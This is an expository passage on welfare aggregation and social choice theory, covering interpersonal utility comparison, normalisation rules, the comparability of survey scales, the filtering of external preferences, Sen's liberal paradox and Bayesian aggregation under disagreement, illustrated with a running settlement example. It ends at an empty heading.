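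Suppose different people's utilities can't be compared at all, and a rule respects unanimous preferences, doesn't jump when utilities change slightly, and ranks two options only by people's utilities from those two. By a version of a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951, the rule must copy one fixed person's ranking. Sen showed in 1970 that using utilities derived from gambles doesn't avoid this result. In a choice between Continue and Merge, Ben's utilities are 0 and 1, but we could just as well write them as 0 and 100 or as 0 and 0.01, so the size of his gain means nothing. Disband's position at 0.3 on his scale does tell us something about him, but the rule can't use it to rank Continue and Merge because Disband is a third option.

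When both levels and differences are comparable, very few rules remain. Suppose a rule for three or more people treats them alike, counts any gain that leaves nobody worse off as an improvement, ignores people whom the choice doesn't affect, and doesn't always favor the better-off when two people's interests conflict. In a result that Blackorby and Bossert call "quite remarkable", such a rule must either rank outcomes by total utility, except perhaps in breaking ties, or be leximin, which applies maximin and then settles ties by looking at the next worst off. Leximin is ruled out if we also require that small changes in utility never make the ranking jump.

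Some rules need more information than this. The prioritarian rule from Sen's dispute with Harsanyi adds up the square roots of well-being, and so ranks levels of 4 and 4 above 0 and 9. If we add 7 to every figure, the same rule ranks 7 and 16 above 11 and 11, by 6.65 to 6.63. To use it, we need a zero point that is meaningful and the same for everyone.

### Preferring to be someone else

Harsanyi's observer found a common scale by comparing being Ana with being Ben. Philosophers call such comparisons extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman explain them with two diners, Makena, who prefers meat to fish, and Laurence, who prefers fish to meat. Makena may also prefer eating meat as Makena, with Makena's tastes, to eating fish as Laurence, with Laurence's tastes, or the reverse. Ranking such options makes levels comparable across people. If the ranking also covers lotteries, the method that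 gave Ana her 0.6 for Merge puts both diners on a single utility scale, which makes differences comparable too.

But Makena can't be Laurence, so it is unclear what she would be preferring. The legal scholar Matthew Adler interprets the supposed preference as a judgement that one of them is better off than the other. Greaves and Lederman reply that this defeats the purpose, which was to derive facts about who is better off from preferences. They compare extended preferences with beliefs about oneself. The philosopher John Perry described being in a supermarket and knowing that someone was spilling sugar without knowing that it was him. When he realised it was, he learned who he was in the scene. Makena's preference is similarly about who to be, and she can have it while knowing she isn't Laurence, just as a sick person can prefer to be well.

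Even so, one person's extended preferences give only that person's scale. Harsanyi thought everyone's scale would be the same. On his view, if Olga would rather be an academic and Neil a banker, we have left the causes of their tastes out of the description. Once we include those causes, both should rank "a banker's life, with a banker's tastes and the upbringing that produced them" in the same place. Broome replies, and Greaves and Lederman agree, that Olga's upbringing also shaped her view of this longer description. She doesn't much value earning a high salary and caring about it, and Neil doesn't much value the academic equivalent. We therefore still have the original problem of combining Olga's scale with Neil's.

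A worse difficulty arises when people disagree about what would be good for them if they were someone else. Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer Merge to Disband. Suppose also that everyone, including Ana and Ben, would rather be Ana after Disband than Ben after Merge, and Ben after Disband than Ana after Merge. A theory that equates well-being with satisfied preferences must respect Ana's and Ben's rankings of their own options, and it should surely respect a comparison on which everybody agrees. The resulting ranking is circular, because Ana after Merge is better off than Ana after Disband, who is better off than Ben after Merge, who is better off than Ben after Disband, who is better off than Ana after Merge.

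Harsanyi's principle of acceptance prevents the circle because it requires anyone who imagines being Ben to rank Ben's options as Ben does. But ordinary rationality doesn't seem to require this. Olga might think so little of a banker's ambitions that, if she had to have them, she would rather live as an academic and leave them unfulfilled.

One can try to enforce the principle by requiring that rational people never prefer a worse life to a better one. Then if two rational people disagree about whether it is better to be Ana or Ben, neither life can be better. Greaves and Lederman argue that in a country of any size, at least one person will dissent from almost any comparison, so hardly any comparisons will hold. A stricter requirement is that rational preferences match the facts about well-being exactly. All rational people then agree, but the theory explains well-being by rational preferences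 and rational preferences by well-being. Greaves and Lederman object that this leaves both without a foundation, and they advise defenders of preference theories to look elsewhere for a way to compare different people's well-being.

### Units taken from the options

Another approach ignores what anyone thinks of other people's lives. It standardises each person's utilities over the available options and then combines them.

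| | Continue | Merge | Disband | Equal lottery over all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges, then add | 1.4 | **1.6** | 1.3 | 1.43 |
| Equal variances, then add | 3.41 | **3.85** | 3.15 | 3.47 |
| Worst option at zero, then multiply | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0.11** |

The equal-range rule, which economists call relative utilitarianism, produced the settlement's original totals. Its main defect is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose someone suggests leasing the site to a quarry. Ana and Chloe place this between their best and worst options, but Ben places it twice as far below Merge as he places Continue. This doubles Ben's range, so the differences between his scores for the original options are halved. The totals become 1.9 for Continue, 1.6 for Merge and 1.65 for Disband. Continue now wins, although nobody's view of the original options has changed.

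Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, warn engineers about the same defect in systems that allocate shared resources such as grid capacity. In their example, two plans tie until the costs of a third plan change, and then one of the two wins. Anyone who controls the list of options can exploit this. We could keep the list constant by including every conceivable outcome, but then Ana's weight in a local decision would depend on the best and worst lives she could possibly lead.

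Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord argued for scaling everyone's utilities to have the same variance in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2020). To do this, we divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from that person's average. The standard deviation is about 0.411 for both Ana and Chloe and about 0.419 for Ben, so Merge still ranks first.

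The equal-variance rule aims to give everyone an equal say, and it differs more from equal ranges when there are more options. Suppose Ana rates five of ten options at 1 and the other five at 0, while Ben rates one at 1 and nine at 0. Ana then has a preference in 25 of the 45 pairs of options, and Ben in only nine. The rule makes up for this by giving each unit of Ben's utility about 1.67 times the weight of Ana's.

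But a variance depends on how we count options. If we list the merger as five plans that differ only in the date of the ceremony, which nobody cares about, Continue overtakes Merge by about 4.82 to 4.76. A defender can give the five plans less weight than five real alternatives, but that requires a theory of which options are really different.

Multiplying utilities requires a zero point for each person but not a common unit, because doubling Ana's numbers doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. If we put zero at each resident's worst option, Continue, Merge and Disband all have a product of zero, because each is somebody's worst. An equal lottery over the three gives Ana 0.53, Ben 0.43 and Chloe 0.47, for a product of about 0.11. The best lottery gives Merge a 46 per cent chance, Disband 32 and Continue 22, which raises the product only slightly, to about 0.113.

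A collective ranking that satisfies expected utility theory can't place a lottery over tied options above the options themselves. The product does, so it violates a premise of Harsanyi's theorem, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. People who share Diamond's view of coin tosses may welcome this. But the product also gives some gains no weight. If Merge came with a cure for Ana's bad back that harmed no one, its score would still be zero because of Chloe.

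### The smallest gain a person can notice

The smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice might provide a unit that doesn't depend on the list of options. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed treating this increase as the same amount for everyone. To measure Ana's stake, we would start from Disband, find the smallest improvement she can notice, repeat from there, and count the steps up to Continue.

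The economist Yew-Kwang Ng derived an unweighted sum from this idea in 1975. His main premise was roughly that a change is an improvement if at least half of the people prefer it and nobody prefers things as they were. A change that Ana prefers can meet this condition even if it slightly harms Ben, because he may not notice the loss. After several such changes, Ana has made a noticeable gain and Ben has suffered a noticeable loss, and a consistent ranking has to treat their steps as equal.

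This method gives more weight to people who make finer distinctions. Suppose Ana and Chloe can each distinguish 20 steps between their worst and best options, and Ben only 10, with the steps spaced evenly along their utility scales. Continue then scores 28, Merge 22 and Disband 23. Ben counts half as much as Ana or Chloe because he is less discerning, though he may care just as much about the result.

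### Measuring everyone against the same good

A good that everyone wants could also serve as the unit, as money does in a market. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) generalizes this idea. It defines a unit as a rule for changing any situation by a chosen amount, for example by delivering extra truckloads of firewood to every household. Adding zero loads must leave the situation unchanged, and adding two loads and then three must have the same result as adding five.

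Such a rule can measure Ana's preferences if she always prefers more of the good, and if adding the same amount to two situations never reverses her ranking of them. We can then assign utilities to her situations so that *t* more loads always raise her utility by *t*. This fixes her scale except for its zero point. Because the rule makes no reference to anyone's preferences, we can apply it to each person in turn. If it also works for Ben and Chloe, all three people's utilities are in the same unit.

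A planner must rank options by total utility if she uses this unit to compare differences in utility but not levels, treats people alike, follows the Pareto principle, and ranks any two options only by people's utilities from those two. Suppose Ana gains *t* and Ben loses *t*. If this were an improvement, the reverse change would be one too, because the planner treats Ana and Ben alike. But making both changes returns us to where we started, and no situation is better than itself. Transferring utility between people therefore leaves a situation exactly as good as before, and only the total matters. Caradonna and Raines prove that this familiar result still holds when the planner considers only people whose utilities share a unit. Arrow once said of summing, "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add," and their theory is meant to supply utilities that can be added.

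However, a common unit may not exist, and we can test whether it does. If no change would please everybody, there is no good that everybody wants more of. This is the case in the settlement as long as its only options are Continue, Merge, Disband and lotteries among them.

Other goods may also serve as common units. Suppose the gap between each person's worst and best options is worth 30 loads of firewood to Ana and 10 each to Ben and Chloe. The totals are then 34 for Continue, 28 for Merge and 13 for Disband. Now suppose the same gaps are worth 10 extra buses a week each to Ana and Ben, and 20 to Chloe. In buses, Continue scores 18, Merge 16 and Disband 23. Ana counts for a lot in the first case because she has little use for firewood, so it takes many loads to match her stake in the decision. Choosing a good as the unit gives extra weight to people who don't care much about that good.

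Caradonna and Raines show that several rival rules differ in this way. They consider lotteries over sums of money, where everyone agrees on the best and worst prizes. If the unit is a fixed shift of probability from the worst prize to the best, adding utilities in that unit gives the equal-range rule. Other fixed shifts give weighted sums like Harsanyi's. If the unit instead scales each lottery's distance from the worst prize by a constant factor, the comparable utilities are logarithms, and adding logarithms ranks options the same way as multiplying utilities. When people's preferences are diverse enough, these units and mixtures of them are the only common units. This partly answers critics who thought Harsanyi's choice of utilities arbitrary, since most other ways of numbering the same preferences have no common unit, but it doesn't decide between the units that remain.

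Caradonna and Raines also apply the theory to taxes. Three households spend 20, 50 and 80 per cent of their budgets on one good and the rest on another, and the third household has twice the income of each of the others. Reform A raises the price of the first good, and Reform B raises the price of the second by enough to bring in the same revenue. One standard method measures each household's welfare by the money it would need at fixed reference prices to be equally well off. On that measure the total loss is about 1.55 under A and 1.31 under B, so B is better. Caradonna and Raines instead use an equal proportional increase in everything a household consumes as their unit. The total loss is then about 0.65 under A and 0.88 under B, so A is better.

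The reversal comes mainly from the richer household, which spends most of its budget on the first good. Its losses count three times as heavily as the first household's in the money total, while a one per cent cut in consumption counts the same for everyone in the proportional unit. Caradonna and Raines call the money total incoherent because, from some bundles of goods, no small change would raise all three money figures equally.

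That is a good objection to the money total, but it doesn't make A the right reform. These households have other common units. One adds a fixed amount to the square root of a household's consumption of the second good. In that unit the losses come to about 0.75 under A and 0.66 under B, so B is better again.

### Whether people use survey scales alike

Surveys already ask people to rate their satisfaction with their lives on the same scale from 0 to 10, and we could treat one point as the same amount of well-being for each respondent. *The comparability of subjective scales* gives a reason to expect this to work. Respondents want to be understood, so they interpret the scale as they expect other people to interpret it. If everyone does this, Ana's 7 and Ben's 7 will mean roughly the same thing.

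Adding up points makes sense only if the step from 3 to 4 is as big as the step from 7 to 8, and Ana's steps are as big as Ben's. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025, revised June 2026), Kaiser and Lepinteur mainly test the first requirement. They asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to rate their life satisfaction and then to arrange sliders along a line to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. On an index of unevenness from 0 (all gaps are equal) to 1 (a single gap takes up the whole scale), the average was 0.174 among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks. About 36 per cent had meant the gaps to be exactly equal. Other methods, including one that compared people's ratings of their own height with their height in standard units, mostly gave figures between 0.12 and 0.17.

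Kaiser and Lepinteur recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being, varying the spacing between points on the satisfaction scale. If any spacing is allowed, about 60 per cent of the estimates can change sign, so that something that seemed to raise satisfaction seems to lower it. With spacing as uneven as their respondents reported, about a quarter can, including hardly any of the papers' main statistically significant findings. Estimates of trade-offs, such as how much extra income would make up for unemployment, are much less secure, because they vary a lot even with plausible spacing. This is a problem for collective totals, which have to weigh the size of one effect against another.

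A common precaution is to use ordered probit, a statistical model that treats the answers as ranks. Fabian et al. (2024) show that this model still assumes even spacing when the reported answers follow a bell curve. A pilot survey of 128 people by the Happier Lives Institute tentatively supports roughly even spacing, but it was too small to establish whether different people's scales are comparable. The survey also shows how hard it would be to find the meaningful zero that some rules need. On average, respondents put being neither satisfied nor dissatisfied at 5.3 out of 10, and the point at which they would be indifferent between being alive and being dead at 1.3.

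The same person may also read the scale differently over time. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) examine the Easterlin paradox, the finding that average reported happiness in rich countries has barely risen as incomes have grown. They argue that people reinterpret the scale as conditions change, so a 7 in 1955 and a 7 in 2000 can describe quite different lives. They estimate this change from surveys in which Americans rated both their present and past lives. After the correction, American well-being rises substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, in line with income, health and education, but the correction relies on people's memories of their past lives.

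Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of whether different people use a scale alike, in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*. They asked 3,358 online workers, who were diverse but not representative of the population, calibration questions. These have the same true answer for everyone, such as how dark a grey circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. The answers differed substantially, but apart from random error, each person's ratings were close to a stretched and shifted version of everyone else's. Theorists use these two operations to define comparability. For a sum over a fixed group of people, only differences in the stretch matter, because someone who spreads their answers more widely seems to gain and lose more.

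About three-fifths of the variation in how people used the scale carried over from one kind of question to another. Nearly 90 per cent of the variation in the stretch persisted after a typical gap of seven weeks, compared with about half for the shift. Correcting for these habits hardly changed how life satisfaction varied with characteristics such as age and income, but it changed several results for anxiety. It also had a large effect on estimates of inequality. The variance of reported well-being fell by more than half once Benjamin and colleagues removed both differences in scale use and random error.

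The correction also made people's 0-to-100 ratings of their own height and weight agree better with measurements, which suggests that it captures something real about how people use numbers. But it can't fully settle Robbins's doubt. When Ana and Ben rate the same grey circle, any difference between their answers must come from how they see it or how they use the scale. But nobody has found an experience that we know satisfies them both equally.

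## Preferences about other people and disagreement about facts

Even if somebody finds a unit that works for both Ana and Ben, a planner adding up their utilities must still decide which of their preferences to count, because people have preferences about each other's lives as well as their own.

### Counting someone twice

Let *a* measure how well Ana's own life goes, and *b* how well Ben's goes. Ben cares only about himself, so his utility is *b*. Ana gives Ben's interests half the weight of her own, so her utility is *a* + 0.5*b*. The sum is *a* + 1.5*b*. Suppose a grant could add either 1 to *a* or 0.8 to *b*. Giving it to Ben would raise the sum by 1.2, and giving it to Ana would raise it by only 1, although Ana would benefit more from the money than Ben and would rather have it herself. She loses the grant because she gives weight to Ben's interests and he gives none to hers.

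Whether this is a mistake depends on what the sum is meant to measure. If Ana is happier when Ben does well, her happiness is a real gain, and a follower of Bentham has to count it, but only once, so it shouldn't be added again if *a* already includes it. If she only thinks that Ben deserves more, her own life may go no better when he gets it. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, calls these two attitudes "sympathy" and "commitment", following Sen. A preference ordering doesn't show which of them Ana has.

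When Ana and Ben care about each other, each person's utility depends on the other's. Let *A* and *B* be their utilities, and let *r* and *s* be the weights that Ana and Ben give to each other's utility:

*A* = *a* + *rB* and *B* = *b* + *sA*.

Substituting one equation into the other gives

*A* = (*a* + *rb*) / (1 − *rs*) and *B* = (*b* + *sa*) / (1 − *rs*).

If both weights are 0.5, the sum is 2*a* + 2*b*, so equal affection gives neither person extra weight. In general the sum is proportional to (1 + *s*)*a* + (1 + *r*)*b*, so the person who cares less about the other counts for more.

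These formulas make sense only if *rs* is less than 1. If Ana and Ben each value the other's utility as much as their own interests, *A* − *B* must equal *a* and *B* − *A* must equal *b*. These equations have no solution unless *a* + *b* = 0, in which case they have infinitely many. If both weights are 2, Ana's utility is −(*a* + 2*b*)/3, which falls whenever something good happens to either of them. In a larger group, a sensible solution always exists if the weights each person gives to everyone else add up to less than 1.

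Hostility has the opposite effect from affection. Suppose eleven neighbours each dislike Ben enough to subtract 0.1*b* from their own utility. Ben's interests then have a total weight of 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, so the sum rises whenever he suffers. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a majority so prejudiced that it hates even knowing that a small minority lives nearby, and pointed out that a utilitarian calculation might favour removing the minority.

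R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, replied that such cases are far-fetched. He argued that no actual Nazi's wish to be rid of Jews was strong enough to outweigh the victims' suffering, and that our moral intuitions are better suited to ordinary life than to invented examples. But as Chang points out, and Harsanyi conceded, the wish doesn't have to be strong if enough people have it and the victims are few. Giving hostile preferences a smaller weight only raises the number of persecutors needed, from more than ten to more than a hundred if the weight falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The planner can remove the problem only by leaving these preferences out.

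### Which preferences to leave out

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed counting only personal preferences, which concern the goods and opportunities a person gets for himself, and not external preferences, which concern what other people get. A white applicant might want a law school to exclude black students because this improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he holds black people in contempt, which is an external one. Dworkin argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting, because it makes a person's prospects depend on how much others like or respect him as well as on what others need for themselves. His objection applies to Ana's kindness as much as to the neighbours' malice.

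Another legal philosopher, H. L. A. Hart, replied that Dworkin's rule undercounts, because Ana has one set of preferences, like everyone else, and the planner discards part of it. The algebra can't settle this, because *a* + 1.5*b* counts each person's utility once, while *a* + *b* counts each person's interests once. Chang thinks that calling this "double counting" assumes what Dworkin needed to show, and Dworkin later said that he had meant the phrase only as a summary of his argument.

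Dworkin's fuller argument concerns political preferences, such as a Nazi's wish that Jews have less of what they want because they are Jews. Utilitarianism gives everyone's preferences equal weight, so a utilitarian must regard the Nazi's theory as false and, Dworkin argued, can't be neutral about whether it is put into practice. Chang finds no contradiction in rejecting a theory while counting the wishes of its believers. But a utilitarian who counts those wishes has to take the popularity of political doctrines into account, and may have to sacrifice some people's interests because a doctrine she thinks is false is popular. Dworkin's argument also excludes too much. A follower of Rawls rejects utilitarianism as well, so his wish for a more equal society couldn't be counted either.

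Harsanyi excluded less. He set aside people's moral judgements but kept their affection for family and friends, which he treated as part of their personal preferences. He also excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice. On his view, utilitarians want to satisfy other people's preferences out of goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person can't require us to help him hurt another. This rule removes the hostile neighbours' influence, but Ben still counts one and a half times because of Ana's affection, and someone with many friends counts for more than someone with none.

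The political theorist Robert Goodin called rules of this kind "input filters" in a 1986 essay. A right against expulsion would let Williams's minority stay, but the majority's prejudice would still count in decisions about schools, housing and immigration, and might determine the outcome. A filter removes the prejudice from all these decisions. Goodin argued that filtering is compatible with respect for what people want, because people often wish that some of their own desires carried less weight. And if we respect preferences because we respect the people who have them, that gives us no reason to satisfy a preference for degrading someone.

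One objection to filtering preferences is that it brings in a moral theory. The sum was supposed to tell us what is best by combining what people want, but now the planner has to know which wants are acceptable before adding them. Someone who believes in a caste system will say that she has removed his opinion and kept her own. A defender of filters can answer that an unfiltered sum also depends on a moral judgement. Sen compared two ways of making one person better off at another's expense. In one, a government taxes a rich man to help a poor one. In the other, it lets the poor man torture the rich one for pleasure. If everyone's utility is the same in both cases, a rule based only on utilities has to rank them equally, which is itself a moral judgement. The defender is right, but this means a claim about the greatest total is incomplete until the speaker says which preferences went into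 it.

Filtering can also conflict with what everybody wants. Suppose Ana cares about the well-being of her son Ben twice as much as her own, so her utility is *a* + 2*b*, where *a* is her well-being and *b* is his. She can give up 3 units of her own well-being to give him 2. Her utility rises by 1 and his by 2, so both of them want her to do it. But *a* + *b* falls by 1, so a planner who counts only personal preferences must conclude that the gift makes things worse.

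The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell used conflicts of this kind to argue against every notion of fairness. They claimed that any measure of social welfare that depends on more than people's utilities must sometimes rank an option higher even though everyone prefers another. Chang replies that a theory can give the Pareto principle priority over its other principles, so that a filter applies only when people's preferences conflict. The planner would then approve Ana's gift and still ignore the hostile neighbours, because Ben doesn't share their wish. However, such a theory breaks some technical conditions that economists often impose on collective rankings.

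### Sen's liberal paradox

Sen (1970) showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that personal freedom can conflict with unanimity even if nobody adds anything up. He started from a familiar complaint about majority rule, that you should be free to have pink walls or sleep on your belly even if most of your neighbours want your walls white and want you to sleep on your back. Sen turned this into a condition he called "extremely weak", which requires that at least two people each have at least one pair of options, such as pink or white walls, that the collective ranking orders as that person does.

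His example has two characters, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather read the book himself than expose Lewd to it, and Lewd enjoys the thought of Prude having to read it. Whether Prude or nobody reads the book is Prude's business, and he would prefer nobody, so "nobody" must rank above "Prude". Whether Lewd or nobody reads it is Lewd's business, and he would prefer to read it, so "Lewd" must rank above "nobody". Together, these judgements put "Lewd" above "Prude". But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so the Pareto principle puts "Prude" above "Lewd". The ranking is therefore circular, and no option is best. Sen proved that every rule that accepts all possible preferences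 and respects both the Pareto principle and these personal choices sometimes produces such a circle.

Adding up scores avoids the circle by overriding one of the two freedoms. If each man's best, middle and worst options get 1, 0.5 and 0, "Prude reads it" wins with 1.5, so Prude gets the book even though he doesn't want to read it.

The circle comes from external preferences. If Prude cared only about his own reading, he would be content with either option in which he doesn't read the book. If Lewd cared only about his, he would want to read it. "Lewd reads it" would then be at least as good as anything else for both of them, and the circle would disappear. But a planner who ignored their external preferences would be overriding something both men actually want. Sen was willing to do that, and concluded that the Pareto principle is not acceptable as a universal rule.

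Chang would let people trade their rights instead. Prude can promise to read the book if Lewd promises to leave it alone. Both prefer this outcome to Lewd's reading it, and neither loses a freedom against his will. The weak point is enforcement, because once Prude has the book he would rather not open it. Someone would have to check that he reads it, and few liberals would want anyone to do that. According to the science blog Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the conflict can arise even when the theory allows people to describe the same events in different terms, which had been another possible way out.

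### The duel

Prude and Lewd agree about what each option would lead to, but people can also agree on an option because they disagree about what it will lead to. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who plan to fight a duel at dawn, which either can call off. Each values winning at 1, dying at −5 and no duel at 0. Each thinks he has an 85 per cent chance of winning, so he expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = +0.10 from the duel. Both prefer to fight, so the Pareto principle implies that the duel is better than no duel. But if their utilities are on a common scale, the total after the duel is 1 − 5 = −4, whoever wins.

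The two men's chances of winning can't add up to 170 per cent, so at least one of them must be overestimating his chances, even if we don't know who is the better shot. The duel is worthwhile for each man only if his chance of winning is more than five in six, which can't be true of both.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, an essay written in 1997, calls agreement spurious when people reach it for conflicting reasons. His example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to sweep away their old way of life. The rest want it because they expect it to bring a little convenience and leave their way of life intact. Mongin thinks that an organisation offering to pay for the bridge should give their agreement no weight, because an observer judging collective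 welfare is supposed to take her reasons from the people, and here those reasons conflict.

Mongin applies the argument even when nobody is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics want the first effect and put up with the second, while sentimentalists do the reverse. Mongin denies that their shared support for the bridge settles anything here either. This is harder to accept, because most trade also depends on people wanting different things. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, distinguish differences in taste from differences in belief. Tastes can't be wrong, so trade between people with different tastes is generally welcome, whereas a trade that depends on incompatible beliefs suggests that somebody has made a mistake. Mongin could answer that ordinary trade is good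 because it makes both parties better off. He treats this as a separate principle from following their preferences, and the facts don't show that it applies to the bridge.

### Why somebody gets no weight

Harsanyi avoided these problems in his aggregation theorem by assuming that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. Without that assumption, his premises conflict. Suppose Ana thinks the river has a 70 per cent chance of flooding the settlement next year, and Ben thinks the chance is 20 per cent. Either of them can buy an insurance policy that lowers the buyer's utility by 0.5 units and adds 1 unit if the river floods.

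Ana's policy is a good deal by her own estimate and makes no difference to Ben, so by the Pareto principle it is better overall if she buys it. If the group maximises expected utility and gives Ana any weight, it can reach that conclusion only if its own probability of a flood is above 50 per cent. Ben's policy is a bad deal by his estimate and makes no difference to Ana, so it is better overall if he doesn't buy it. If the group gives Ben any weight, its probability must therefore be below 50 per cent. It can't be both above and below 50 per cent, so the group has to ignore either Ana or Ben.

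Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved an early result of this kind in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*. They assumed that a group forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values, that it accepts any belief everyone shares, and that it never chooses an option when everyone prefers another. The group's beliefs must then copy one person's. Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1993) drops the assumption that the group forms its beliefs and values separately. If people's beliefs and tastes are diverse enough, and the Pareto principle covers only options that everyone strictly prefers, the group must copy one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. The stronger Pareto principle, which also covers cases where some people are indifferent, leaves no solution. In the insurance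 example, the stronger principle rules out ignoring Ben, because his refusal has to make the outcome strictly better.

A sensible planner would let Ana insure her house and let Ben go without. This respects both of them, but no single estimate of flood risk could justify both decisions. Anyone who defends the planner must therefore give up expected utility theory for the group. According to Mongin, most writers would rather keep that theory and give up the Pareto principle.

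### Keeping unanimity where beliefs agree

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep part of the principle. They apply it only to options whose possible results have the same probabilities in everyone's eyes. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities and its probabilities are a weighted average of individual probabilities. (Ruling out negative weights takes further conditions.)

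A rule about shared beliefs also determines what the group believes when people disagree. Suppose everybody gives rain tomorrow a 50 per cent chance. Then everyone is indifferent between a prize if it rains and the same prize if it doesn't, so the group must be indifferent too, which means it also gives rain a 50 per cent chance. Gilboa and colleagues assume a very rich set of events, including many on which everyone agrees, and only averages of people's probabilities match the shared probability on all of those events.

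Averaging the two men's probabilities equally gives each a 50 per cent chance of winning the duel. Each man's expected utility is then −2, the total is −4, and the group prefers peace. Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that the men's agreement doesn't justify the duel, not that anyone should stop it.

The repair has a drawback in the insurance case. With equal weights, the group puts the chance of a flood at 45 per cent, so it judges Ana's policy a bad buy, although she wants it and nobody else minds. The no-betting condition of 2013 is more permissive. Under it, the group follows a unanimous preference whenever a single belief, if everyone shared it, could make sense of everyone's preference. No shared belief could make both duellists want to fight, so the condition doesn't cover the duel. It does cover Ana's purchase, which would make sense if everyone put the chance of a flood at 70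 per cent. But it also covers Ben's refusal, which would make sense at 20 per cent, so a group that follows this condition still can't base all its verdicts on one probability.

Shared beliefs can also be misleading. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn of mostly black balls and a few white ones, look at it and put it back. Suppose 10 per cent of the balls are white, and each person has to say how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, that is, none or two. Someone who drew white will say 10 per cent, the chance that the other person also drew white, and someone who drew black will say 90 per cent. If both say 10 per cent, their average is also 10 per cent, but an observer who knows the set-up can work out that both drew white and the number is certainly even.

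Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, object that the restricted principle binds a group to the probability its members agree on, even if they agree only because each lacks what another knows. A planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the principle would already know enough to pool their information. Pivato and Tchouante also think that one theorem shouldn't settle both what a group should believe and how to weigh its members' interests, because the first is a matter of evidence and the second a matter of ethics.

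Pivato and Tchouante deal with the ethical question by using events on which people with very different beliefs almost agree. Ana and Ben may disagree about how high the river will rise, but both will give a probability of about one half to the claim that the sixth decimal place of its height in metres is even. Their probabilities get closer with each further decimal place. Pivato and Tchouante apply a Pareto principle only to preferences about sequences of such gambles, and prove that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, while its beliefs remain open. A second principle covers gambles with two possible results that everyone ranks the same way. If everyone has precise probabilities, this principle implies that the group's beliefs are an average of individual beliefs, but it doesn't restrict the group's utility. Someone can therefore accept Harsanyi's sum and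 still reject averaging beliefs.

### People without exact probabilities

Few people could say whether they think the chance of a flood is 70 or 71 per cent, and such imprecise beliefs might leave room for compromise. A group's beliefs can be imprecise even when each member's are precise. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) lets society hold a set of probabilities, each a weighted average of its members' probabilities, so that society adds no uncertainty beyond its members' disagreement.

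If the members' own beliefs are vague and the full Pareto principle applies, the group's beliefs are more restricted. Suppose Ana thinks the chance of a flood is between 60 and 80 per cent, and prefers one option to another only if it does better at every probability in that range. In 2016 Eric Danan and colleagues showed that the group's range must lie inside the range of every member who has positive weight. If Ben's range is 50 to 65 per cent and both he and Ana have positive weight, the group's range must lie between 60 and 65 per cent. If Ben's range is 10 to 30 per cent, it doesn't overlap with Ana's, so one of them must have no weight.

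In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (latest version February 2026), Kensei Nakamura allows people to treat some probabilities as more plausible than others. Each person attaches a penalty to every probability, which is zero for the most plausible ones and larger for less plausible ones. Ana ranks one option at least as high as another if, at every probability, its expected utility plus the penalty is at least the other's expected utility. The larger the penalty, the further the first option's expected utility can fall below the other's at that probability without changing her ranking.

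*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* proves that if people's tastes are diverse enough, the group's penalty at each probability must be at least as large as any person's penalty multiplied by that person's weight. The group must also have some probability with no penalty, and everyone with positive weight must find that probability among the most plausible. This more realistic model of belief makes the impossibility harder to avoid, because if Ana finds 70 per cent the most plausible and Ben finds 69 per cent the most plausible, one of them gets no weight, even if each thinks the other's figure is almost as good.

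Vague tastes cause less trouble than vague beliefs about probabilities. Suppose Ana and Ben prefer Merge to Disband and Chloe can't rank them. The ordinary Pareto principle doesn't apply, but none of the three thinks Disband is at least as good as Merge. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* requires the group not to think so either. The group can comply by including a weighted sum for every combination of the utility functions its members are considering. It can always form these sums, however much the utilities differ, whereas no probability lies in two ranges that don't overlap.

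## Whether a total can be better without being better for someone

Suppose the planner has found a common unit, decided which preferences to count and settled every question of fact. Suppose also that the residents' utilities measure how well their lives would go. In the settlement's original figures, Merge has a higher total than Continue, though merging is better for Ben and worse for Ana and Chloe. Someone who says that merging is also better overall is making a fourth judgement, beyond the three about each resident, and Ana can ask whose standpoint it expresses.

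### One death or five

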